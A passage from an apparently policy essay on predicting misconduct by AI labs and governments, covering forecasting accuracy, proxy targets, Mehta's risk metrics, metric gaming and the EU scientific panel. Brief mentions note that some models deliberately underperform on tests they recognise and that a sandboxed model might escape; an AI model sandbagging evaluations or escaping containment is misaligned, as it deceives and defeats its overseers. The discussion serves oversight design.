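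*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) predicts something closer to the abuse of power: whether a country will drop at least one level within two years on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. This happens in about 4% of cases, and the paper reports good accuracy in tests. However, scholars can disagree about how democratic a country is, and their standards may change. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little mentions his earlier argument that democracy ratings may have fallen partly because the experts who assign them have become more pessimistic. A monitor using such ratings might therefore predict changes in the experts' mood rather than changes in how countries are governed.

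Some published forecasts of civil war looked far more accurate than any of this. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) checked twelve papers whose researchers had shared all their code and data. They found errors only in the four papers that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression. In each case the cause was data leakage, which happens when a model gets information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use.

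In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so the two sets were no longer separate. In another, some of the inputs were close proxies for civil war itself. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the other, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

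Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. If a monitor keeps its code and data secret, outsiders will have little reason to believe its accuracy figures. Nine of the twelve papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated one for a model whose test data contained only eleven outbreaks of war. The model's AUC was 0.85, but the true value could plausibly have been between 0.66 and 0.95. The monitor of eight labs would need about seven years to record eleven events.

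### Language models as forecasters

Language models can draw on general knowledge and current news without any training on past misconduct by labs, so the shortage of data may limit them less. Some appear to forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. By July 2026 several more systems had reached that level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

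Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges this and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. A more recent contest avoids the problem because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. On questions of this kind, the best AI forecasters are now roughly as good as the best people.

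But these contests use questions whose answers become public. ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price on questions from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price. There is no such price for the chance that a lab is hiding a training run, and the answer might never become public.

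It would also be hard to test a language model on old scandals, because its training data may include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* is similarly skeptical of claims of superhuman accuracy based on past questions, because many of the researchers behind them admit that information leaked into their tests. Google DeepMind and xAI built some of the best systems on ForecastBench, and they are among the companies that a monitor of AI labs would have to watch.

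### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues object to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight with especially serious consequences. One was COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Others help companies decide whom to hire or insure.

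Wang and colleagues identified seven flaws and found evidence of all seven in every system they examined. Some of this evidence is partial, and for Velogica, a life insurance tool, all of it is indirect, partly because developers publish so little. Still, they conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the people who build and use them can show otherwise.

Defenders of institutional monitoring could reply that this critique is about individuals, while their system would monitor organisations and only start inquiries. The table shows how far each flaw still applies given these differences.

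| Flaw | Example from Wang and colleagues | A lab, if a flag leads only to an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend | Weaker: an inspector mainly needs to know where to look |
| The target isn't what people really care about | Arrests stand in for crime | Equally strong: undeclared training stands in for danger |
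| Training data don't match real use | Patterns in one place fail in another | Stronger: labs change quickly |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS did no better than people with little legal expertise | Stronger: there are very few cases |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated score can't give them equal false-alarm rates | Weaker: the monitor can examine each lab separately |
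| Proper appeals use up the time that automation saves | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Weaker: four flags a year leave time for a full hearing |
| People adapt to the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords | Stronger: labs have more money and expertise |

The paper's own definition supports part of the reply. It excludes software that sends police patrols to particular areas, because that software doesn't make decisions about individuals. Wang and colleagues add that systems outside their definition aren't necessarily legitimate, but they don't argue against those systems in general.

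Using flags only to open inquiries helps less. One of the eight systems, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, only helps officials decide whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment. Wang and colleagues point out that it predicts maltreatment only indirectly, through whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of several more reports within two years. An investigation is a serious burden for a family even if it finds nothing. A lab can bear one more easily, but news of an inquiry could still frighten its investors, and a government could start one to pressure a company it disliked.

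Wang and colleagues argue that a predictive system needs a stronger justification when its consequences are severe or when people can't avoid it. A frontier lab can't easily avoid its regulator, but unlike most families, it can afford lawyers and technical experts to contest a flag. A monitor for AI labs would therefore probably treat its subjects less unjustly than the systems in the paper do. It might also be less accurate, since the remaining flaws mostly concern accuracy.

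*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that an institution that starts using predictions is changing its policy, so researchers should measure whether people end up better off. The results of using predictions vary widely. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advice guided by data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. A Wisconsin system for identifying pupils likely to drop out seems to have had little or no effect. In another experiment, officials who helped people find jobs mostly ignored the computer's recommendations.

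fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* warns that policymakers often ignore forecasts. A monitor of AI labs would therefore have to show that using its flags works better than what inspectors would otherwise do, such as visiting every lab each quarter. But a randomised trial with four labs in each group would be too small to show much.

Liu and colleagues' approach also assumes that a few officials make decisions about many people, who can only respond or appeal. But frontier labs can lobby the officials' superiors or threaten to move abroad, and national governments can sometimes change the law that created the monitor.

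### What a monitor could use instead

These problems mostly affect systems that learn from past cases of misconduct. Anomaly detection doesn't need such cases, because it looks for departures from normal behaviour. A power company, for example, can compare a site's electricity use with last month's and see when the pattern changes. There are plenty of ordinary days to test on, so the monitor can measure its false-alarm rate well, at least until normal behaviour changes.

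It could measure recall by staging events. With a willing data centre operator, it could arrange 61 training runs at times unknown to the analysts and count how many they detected. That would give the ten-point margin without waiting 38 years. The result would apply only to the kinds of runs it staged, and a lab trying to hide might do things nobody had thought to test.

Rule checks are simpler still, and they produced most of the alerts in Zhejiang. A monitor could check whether a lab had sent in its quarterly summary of internal risks on time, or whether a site's power use was possible given its declared number of chips. The lab could see exactly which rule it was accused of breaking and dispute the facts. But a rule catches only what its author anticipated, and a lab that knows the rules can stay just within them.

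For questions that neither method can answer, a monitor could ask experts for probabilities and check how accurate their past forecasts were. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists, collected such forecasts about American democracy, and Little checked them against what happened. An average of 254 experts forecast each of 69 harmful events. On average, they gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% happened. The experts who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic, and they did only slightly better than guessing.

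The group's combined judgement was much better. Of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than a 50% chance, only one happened. Of the 16 events with a median above 75%, 13 happened. Little combined the forecasts and corrected them for pessimism, which reduced the average squared error to 0.10, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. He describes no test of the correction on new events, so the 0.10 figure may somewhat understate the method's error.

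A panel on AI labs could build a similar record by predicting dozens of public events a year, such as whether a lab will release a model by a certain date. The monitor could then correct for experts who always expect the worst or the best of a lab. But the monitor would have much less evidence of how accurate the experts are on matters the lab keeps secret.

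## What the system should be asked to predict

Rule checks, anomaly detection and expert panels can work with few past cases, but someone still has to decide which event they should look for. That event will be a proxy for danger, corruption or abuse of power, because no database records these directly.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes several ways a proxy can differ from the thing it stands for. It may cover only part of that thing, as a step count covers only part of health. It may cover every part but weight the parts wrongly, as an index would if it counted a late report and a stolen model equally. Or it may measure something separate that tends to occur alongside the thing it stands for. Undeclared training is a proxy of this last kind, since an undeclared run can be harmless and a declared one dangerous.

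### Sustained complaints in Chicago

Stoddard and colleagues wanted to predict misconduct by Chicago police officers, but the department's records contained only complaints. Investigators sustained 3.1% of on-duty complaints, so a target of sustained complaints leaves out almost all of them, including true ones that nobody could prove. A target of all complaints includes false ones and ones about lawful arrests. The researchers trained a model on each target and tested both models on both targets, each time flagging the 5% of officers with the highest predicted risk.

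| Model trained on | Recall for sustained complaints | Recall for all complaints | Variation in scores explained by activity and assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained complaints | 22.2% | 15.5% | 41% |
| All complaints | 20.8% | 17.5% | 67% |

Each model was better at predicting the outcome it was trained on. In a department of 12,000, the model trained on all complaints would miss about three more of the 228 officers who go on to have a sustained complaint. But it would identify more officers whose complaints investigators did not sustain, and some of those complaints are true.

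The difference is bigger in the last column. Two thirds of the variation in the second model's scores is associated with how active officers are and where they work, so officers would have a much stronger case that this model penalises hard work. The researchers used sustained complaints for their main results, although that made the target depend on investigators' judgement.

For off-duty misconduct, such as domestic violence, they instead chose the model trained on all complaints, of which investigators had sustained 21.7%. It predicted sustained complaints nearly as well as a model trained only on those (a recall of 21.3% versus 22.3%) and predicted the rest slightly better. The right target therefore depends on how well a particular complaints process works, and a monitor has to test this.

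A system with a strict target can still use unproven complaints as inputs. In the study, a model given only past complaints against officers had a recall of 16%, which fell to 9% when it was given only the sustained complaints. A monitor of AI labs could likewise use unproven complaints from employees as inputs, while counting a flag as correct only if an inquiry confirmed a violation.

### A risk score for judges

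In 2016 a group of American researchers planned to build a platform for auditing the algorithms that courts use to assess defendants before trial. They asked community organisers to help design it, but the organisers refused. The organisers said the real problem was a punitive courtroom culture, and that the same court data could show how judges decide whom to release. *Refusal in Data Ethics* (Barabas 2022) describes how the team instead built a tool that scores judges by the risk that they will unlawfully jail someone before trial.

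Ordinary pretrial tools predict a defendant's "failure to appear" in court, but this one predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution by setting unaffordable bail without due process. *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, written by the tool's makers, explains how they measured this. In the jurisdiction they studied, a judge must set bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review the decision if the defendant is still in jail 24 hours later. The makers therefore counted any bail decision that kept someone in jail for more than 48 hours as a failure to adhere.

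This definition is right only if the person stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail. Some defendants stay because another authority, such as the immigration service, has asked the jail to hold them. The definition also treats every detention beyond 48 hours as unlawful. A judge who held the review, listened to both lawyers and found good reasons to leave the bail unchanged gets the same label as one who skipped the review. Judges who handle more serious charges will probably look worse, even if they follow the law. No court had ruled that these detentions broke the Constitution, so the tool predicts long detention rather than constitutional violations.

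The makers report an AUC of 0.79 and call this a substantial improvement on tools that score defendants. They compare it with 0.66 for the Public Safety Assessment and 65% for COMPAS, but the COMPAS figure measures accuracy, not AUC, and the three tools predict different things. They also searched the web for judges' ages, marital status and education, and used these as inputs. Such details can identify a judge, and the makers do not report whether they kept each judge's cases together when they tested the model, as the researchers in Brazil did with each town's data.

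MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* describes its tool for scoring judges as a "speculative project" that "flipped the script" on risk assessment. Barabas writes that it was meant to shift attention from the risk posed by defendants to the accountability of powerful people. Another paper from the project, *Studying up*, asks researchers on algorithmic fairness to turn their questions "upward" in the same way. Courts record personal details about defendants but not about judges, and a reader who thinks it unfair to score a judge by marital status may start to wonder about scoring defendants that way. The tool makes this argument well even with a loose definition of what it predicts, but to monitor judges it would need a much tighter one, such as "the judge did not hold the required review".

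Other researchers have chosen targets that don't require anyone to say what is unconstitutional. Government Technology's *Criminal Justice Algorithm Predicts Risk of Biased Sentencing* describes a tool for US federal courts, built by members of the American Civil Liberties Union, Carnegie Mellon University and other groups. The tool predicts how likely a judge is to give an unusually long sentence, using details that should be irrelevant, such as the judge's and the defendant's race.

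A monitor could also look for inconsistent decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, a magistrate repeated their own earlier decision about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. These figures show that a defendant's freedom depends heavily on who hears the case, but not which magistrate is wrong. A monitor that looked only for inconsistency would also detect nothing if all 21 magistrates were equally harsh.

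The same researchers tried to explain each magistrate's decisions with short sets of rules. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions didn't fit any good set. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these cases and traced every one to a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or a relevant detail missing from the database. Bias or corruption could in theory also produce unexplained decisions, but a monitor that used them as a proxy for misconduct would have sent inspectors to investigate cases like these.

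### Candidate targets for AI labs

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early-warning system for the models that labs use internally. Labs and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security compromises, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. These categories are useful for sorting reports but too broad to predict. A target has to be narrow enough for two people with the same evidence to agree on whether it happened.

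The system should be asked to predict **whether a lab will breach its own safety framework**, which sets out the tests and safeguards the lab will apply as its models become more capable. Anyone can read these promises, but usually only the lab can see whether it kept them. A breach is much easier to establish if the promise is specific, such as testing every model before staff use it, than if the lab only promised "adequate" safeguards.

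A lab can also rewrite the framework. Mehta notes that Anthropic's earlier policies contained commitments to pause or halt, and that a new version in February 2026 replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Whatever its reasons, a lab can't breach a promise it has withdrawn, so a simple count of breaches would make the lab look safer. The monitor could avoid this by treating each weakened promise as a separate event.

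**An unreported incident.** Whether a lab discovered an incident and failed to report it by the legal deadline is a better target than the number of incidents it reports, because counting reports would punish the most honest labs. The monitor can only detect an unreported incident with evidence from someone else, such as a customer, an employee or another lab. In Mehta's system, a government coordinator would notice when the same jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) worked on models from two or more labs in the same period. If a third lab had a similar model and had reported nothing, the coordinator could ask why. But California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a lab could avoid triggering it by not looking too closely at strange logs.

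**Undeclared internal use of a strong model.** This target depends on a rule that defines "strong" and specifies what labs must declare. Power readings would help little, because a model probably draws power in much the same way whether staff or customers use it. The best evidence is the lab's record of who used which model. A lab could evade the target by calling the use a "test" or by making one vague declaration that covers everything. A target such as "more than 100 employees used an undeclared model for over a week" would be harder to evade, though a lab might then limit use to 100 employees.

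**A security breach** may go unnoticed even by the lab, because a thief can copy a model without removing anything. The lab is also the victim, so a high predicted risk of theft may only mean that it has something worth stealing. If the concern is misconduct, the system should predict whether a lab will leave a serious security flaw unfixed after an agreed deadline. A lab could game this target by not searching for flaws, and it could hide breaches by keeping fewer logs.

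**A jump in capability** may be a sign that a monitor should watch everything else more closely, though it isn't misconduct and labs work hard to achieve it. Mehta suggests a public index for the whole industry, based on how quickly its riskiest models are growing, which of them have crossed danger thresholds in tests, and trends on standard benchmarks. If the index rose, the coordinator would have to decide openly whether to tighten the rules. Outsiders can test released models, but a lab can keep its internal results private. Mehta also cites research showing that some models deliberately do worse on tests they recognise, so a low score might mislead the lab as well.

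### Candidate targets for governments

As the Chinese cases suggest, rigged procurement is the easiest of these to observe. But a system that looks for rival bids sent from the same computer stops working once the bidders use separate computers. Officials can also split a contract into pieces too small to need a tender, or write a specification that only a friend's company can meet, which may even be legal. National governments, unlike small towns, can also classify the contract.

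To show that surveillance was unlawful, a monitor must establish both that an agency watched someone and that the law forbade it. Agencies keep their surveillance secret, and courts may take years to decide whether it was legal. Counting warrants could be badly misleading, because an agency that never applies for one may be the worst offender. A better target is "collected data without a warrant that the law requires", but only inspectors with access to secret files could check it. The agency could also avoid this target by buying the data from a private broker, and the government could change the law so that no warrant is required.

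Defiance of courts is much easier to define. A court order is written and often sets a deadline, and the people who won the case have good reason to complain if officials ignore it. A monitor could predict whether a government will miss a deadline when no higher court has paused the order. The government could game this measure by complying only on paper, for example by releasing a prisoner and then arresting him on another charge. It could also appoint judges who won't rule against it. The number of defied orders would then fall to zero as the courts lost their independence, so the monitor should also track how often people win cases against the government.

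The targets also differ in how often they occur and in who could dispute a flag. Several of the frequencies below are rough judgements because nobody can count hidden events.

| Target | How often it happens | Who could dispute a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a lab's framework | Probably a few cases a year at most, since labs release few major models | The lab, over what its promise meant |
| Unreported incident | Unknown | The lab, over how serious the incident was and when it found out |
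| Undeclared internal use | Internal use before release is routine, but how often labs fail to declare it is unknown | The lab, over what counts as use |
| Security breach | Attempts are probably common and successful thefts rare | The lab, and any employee or supplier who gets the blame |
| Jump in capability | Probably several times a year across the industry | Labs and outside testers, over whether the test was sound |
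| Rigged procurement | Common in some places, as Brazil's audits suggest | Bidders and officials, using the tender documents |
| Unlawful surveillance | Unknown | The agency, though the people it watched rarely know enough to take part |
| Defiance of courts | Open refusal is probably rare and delay more common | The government, before the court that made the order |

A new monitor would do best to start by predicting missed deadlines, such as a lab failing to run a test it promised or a ministry failing to carry out a court order. Any dispute would then be about a date and a document. These failures are less frightening than a stolen model or a secret surveillance programme, but the monitor could find out within weeks whether its flags were right.

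### Measuring risk instead of predicting an event

Mehta instead measures how much harm a model could do. The idea comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators strengthened the rules that require banks to hold more capital to absorb losses if they take bigger risks. In Mehta's system, a lab with a riskier model would have to do more testing, accept more audits and restrict what the model can do. Three metrics determine how strict these requirements are.

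The first is effective compute at risk, which estimates how far the damage would spread if the model's goals turned out to be wrong:

compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that can't act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, where 1 is the reach of the most widely used model.

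Mehta works through an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers at a lab use as an assistant. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has many tools and a long memory but can't release software by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, since it contributes code to a system that the lab's products depend on. That gives:

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The lab has only partly disclosed what the model can do, so its true autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta's rule is to use the upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10^25, so the lab's incomplete disclosure puts the model in that tier.

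The second metric, cumulative red-team hours, shows how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its weaknesses. Each hour counts for less if the tester depends on the lab or has limited access to the model.

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
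| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The example requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X falls well short.

The third metric, the alignment robustness score, measures from 0 to 1 how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. Model X scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. Because it fails all three metrics, the lab must isolate it from most of the network, stop it from contributing code until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for more outside testing. All the numbers, including the thresholds, are illustrative.

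Because the metric multiplies its factors, it can understate the risk from a model that a lab keeps isolated. If Model X ran in a sandbox, with no connection to other systems, its reach would be close to zero and so would its compute at risk. Yet it would be just as capable, and the lab could connect it to other systems in an afternoon. It might also escape, or somebody might steal it. The metric covers only the reach that the lab has given the model, which may be less than the reach the model could get.

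Mehta proposes recalculating the score whenever the model's reach changes, and setting a small minimum value of R for any model above a certain level of capability. With a minimum of 0.05, a sandboxed Model X would score about 1 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold for the strictest tier. To reach that tier at an autonomy of 0.70, it would need a minimum of about 0.24, which is higher than its estimated reach when 400 people were using it. The minimum also applies only to R, so a sandbox that takes away the model's tools still brings A, and therefore the product, close to zero.

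Measuring autonomy against the rest of the industry creates a further difficulty. If a rival launched a system twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute at risk would halve, even though Model X itself had not changed. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. That makes sense for finding the riskiest current model, but less for deciding whether a model is safe.

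None of the three metrics gives the chance of a specified event, so nobody can calculate their precision or recall. Mehta accepts that these estimates still need calibration and proposes exercises in which one team stages an emergency, such as an insider stealing a model, and another responds. These exercises would show whether the system helps people react faster, but they would be much weaker evidence that a model with twice the compute at risk is twice as dangerous.

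### Gaming the metrics

Mehta considers gaming the most structurally important way the system could fail. For example, Model X needs another 412 weighted red-team hours. The national institute could supply them in 412 hours with full access, or in 1,030 hours with its current access. This difference rewards the lab for giving outsiders more access. But the lab could also pass by having its own team do another 1,373 hours, without showing anyone anything new. Mehta would give less credit for hours that repeat earlier tests, which helps, but somebody would have to judge which tests are repeats.

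Banks have done something similar for years. The capital a bank needs depends on its risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Large banks are allowed to calculate some of these weights with their own models, and Mehta describes how they chose assumptions that made their assets look safer. Regulators responded with an output floor, which prevents a bank's total from falling below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

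For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach that any trained evaluator would apply the same way. Labs would publish both their own figure and the standard one, and outside auditors could check how the labs chose the factors. The standard figure would be the floor. Copying the banks' percentage would be a mistake in a system with tiers. If the tables gave Model X its cautious score of 6.4 × 10^25, a lab allowed to go down to 72.5% of that could report 4.6 × 10^25 and avoid the strictest tier.

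The comparison with banks also has limits, as Mehta admits. Auditors can check whether a bank's accounts balance, but no similar check exists for a model's capability. Of the three factors, only computing power leaves much evidence outside the lab, in chips and electricity use. Evaluators would rely mainly on the lab for information about autonomy and reach.

Neth's paper helps explain when gaming does real damage. It discusses Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people aim for it, and gives a simple example with two good things, x and y. Their total value is x + y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y from exceeding 20. Suppose x is the amount of testing a lab does, which the monitor measures, and y is how rigorous the tests are, which it doesn't. A lab that cares only about its score will put everything into x, which reaches about 4.25 while y drops to zero.

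The metric makes careful labs considerably worse and careless labs slightly better. A careful lab that started with 3 of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, while a careless lab that started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25.

A minimum standard for y, which nobody measures, would prevent most of this. If inspectors made sure that y never fell below 2, a lab trying to maximize its score could raise x only to 4, and the total would be 6, as high as the careful lab's was at the start. Inspectors could enforce the minimum without measuring the quality of every test, by repeating a few chosen at random and rejecting the lab's hours if its testers had missed something obvious.

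## Who decides the target and the alarm level

Monitoring requires a rule that makes a skipped test a breach and a threshold for how suspicious a site must look before inspectors visit. The second premise is that someone with proper authority can set both. Brin suspected that elites would write such definitions themselves. How easily they could do so depends on whether one body makes all the decisions.

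### Three separate powers

Predictive monitoring involves three powers. The first is to define the target, such as undeclared training above 10^26 operations. The second is to set the alarm level, such as a 10% chance that such training is happening. The third is to decide whether a particular case has reached that level.

That last decision is rarely automatic. Suppose the score of the data centre in the invented case rises to 14% one night. An analyst blames a faulty meter, discards the readings and recalculates. The score falls to 6%, so the site never gets a flag. An official who can discard data like this without leaving a record can protect any lab, even if a legislature defined the target carefully.

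Zhejiang's discipline commission writes the rules, runs the system and checks the alerts. A body that does all three can change any of them to get the result it wants, and outsiders will struggle to tell which one it changed.

### Who pays for the alarm level

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 data centres, of which 50 are hiding a training run. Ten sites have a score of 90%, twenty have 60%, fifty have 20%, two hundred have 5%, and the other 720 have 1.25%. The scores are accurate, so 12 of the twenty sites at 60% are guilty, and so on. The monitor can then choose among these alarm levels:

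| Alarm level | Sites flagged | Guilty sites caught | Guilty sites missed | Honest sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 9 | 41 | 1 |
| 50% | 30 | 21 | 29 | 9 |
| 10% | 80 | 31 | 19 | 49 |
| 2% | 280 | 41 | 9 | 239 |

Lowering the alarm level from 50% to 10% catches ten more guilty sites and sends inspectors to forty more honest ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a guilty site compared with inspecting an honest one, and better statistics can't settle that.

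Let M be the harm from missing a guilty site and F the harm from inspecting an honest one. If a site has a chance p of being guilty, leaving it alone costs p × M on average, and inspecting it costs (1 − p) × F. This assumes that an inspection prevents all the harm. The monitor should inspect when the first cost is larger, which happens when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best alarm level is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 49 times as bad, the best level is 2%, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Anyone who picks an alarm level is therefore deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if they never write the ratio down.

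A false alarm takes up an honest lab's staff time and may lower its share price, while most of the harm from a dangerous hidden model would reach people outside the company. Even an entirely honest lab is therefore likely to prefer a higher alarm level than the public would.

The inspectorate's budget also affects the alarm level. If it has enough staff for only thirty visits, and thirty sites score 60% or more, it can't inspect sites that score below 60%, even if the official alarm level is lower. A finance ministry could therefore raise the alarm level in practice by cutting the inspectorate's funding, without anyone voting to change the rule.

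### Legislatures, regulators and labs

A legislature has the best claim to define the target because its members have to debate in public and voters can remove them. But it would struggle to keep a numerical threshold up to date. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. The 100,000 chips in the invented case would pass the EU threshold in about a day and a half and California's in about two weeks.

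Changes in labs' methods can also make a threshold obsolete. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds predate reasoning models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training. Those thresholds would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate the company as a whole, including its internal models and safety procedures. That also suits a monitor better, since the monitor is trying to predict what the company will do.

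A regulator can change a target or alarm level much faster than a legislature can, and it can hire people who understand the tests. However, Mehta warns that labs may lobby the regulator, hire its former staff and shape the wording of its rules. Conversely, a government could use safety reporting to coerce labs or punish those that fall out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include a waiting period before officials can join labs, disclosure of private meetings, and laws that limit what the regulator may do with the data.

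These remedies would not stop an elected government from changing the regulator's policy. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council decides which financial firms are important enough to need stricter supervision. Mehta notes that the Council tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026.

Labs are usually the first to know what a new model can do, and they can write a test for it within days. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, they also divide responsibility for managing serious risks among their own staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that each provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The provider describes who holds each one in its safety framework.

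This makes it clearer whom to question when something goes wrong, but all of those people work for the lab. The lab would still write the target, set the alarm level and decide whether a result had crossed it, and it can rewrite its framework later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups and others object that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about computing power and test results. Labs should help write the tests, but they should not make the final decision on whether they passed.

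### Negotiated targets and private monitors

The parties to a US police consent decree negotiate its terms. A department that helped write a target can't easily call it absurd later, and it can't withdraw from the decree whenever it likes. But somebody needs enough legal leverage to make the department negotiate, and people outside the negotiation may have no say.

Negotiators may also leave the most important choice, what the system should predict, to technical staff. Chicago's decree requires an early intervention system, but the researchers still had to work out which complaints it should predict. Negotiators for an AI lab would need to agree on the exact event to predict and the alarm level, as well as on having a system.

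Ball's proposal would have a government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Competition between certifiers might produce better tests than a single regulator would, but a certifier that needs labs to choose it has a reason to keep its alarm level high, so that it flags fewer problems. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a lab with something to hide could still stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits.

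Mehta describes a related idea in which governments audit private regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve. This would at least keep the certifiers from defining their own target.

Civil-society groups that use public data can set their own targets without anyone's permission. The Early Warning Project, for example, decides what counts as a mass killing and publishes its ranking, and no government on the list can veto its place. But such groups can't compel a lab to hand over records, and the public can't vote them out if they define a target badly. They are most useful as a check on an official monitor, since they can publish a different target and show which cases the official target misses.

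### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has gone furthest in giving these powers to different bodies. Its legislators defined the category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, this category covers models with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The European Commission can also add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, after considering criteria such as its number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users. Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

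A scientific panel of up to 60 experts can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *Article 90*, on the Commission's site, requires the panel to have "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions of Article 51.

The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and include anything else the panel considers relevant. The panel doesn't have to prove its suspicion or give a probability, so each expert has to decide how strong the reasons must be. Both grounds concern models, not companies, so if a lab hid an incident, the panel could send an alert only if it also suspected that one of the lab's models met one of those grounds.

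#### How an alert works

The alarm level depends partly on how the panel votes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, which is 31 if all 60 places are filled. If fifteen of those members didn't take part, an alert would still need 31 of the 45 votes cast, or 69%. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object, so the same fifteen members could make an alert easier to pass by not taking part.

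The AI Office has two weeks to decide how to respond to an alert. It can ask the provider for information, evaluate the model or request changes. An alert can also lead the Commission to add the model to the systemic-risk category. Otherwise, the Office closes the alert. The Office can ask the panel for more information at any time, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel provides that information.

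The panel can also ask for a provider's documents if a third of its members, or 20 out of 60, support the request. The AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or foresees risks to confidentiality. If it agrees, only the expert leading the task and two colleagues may see the documents. Most of the 31 members who vote for an alert may therefore have to trust what those three tell them.

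#### Conflicts of interest

During their two-year term, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that people might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The AI Office publishes the declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

The regulation does not expressly ban recent former employees or shareholders, so any conflicts of interest they have must be caught through the selection process and the declarations. It also does not specify whether an expert can serve if their employer has a contract with a lab but they do not. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the others come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

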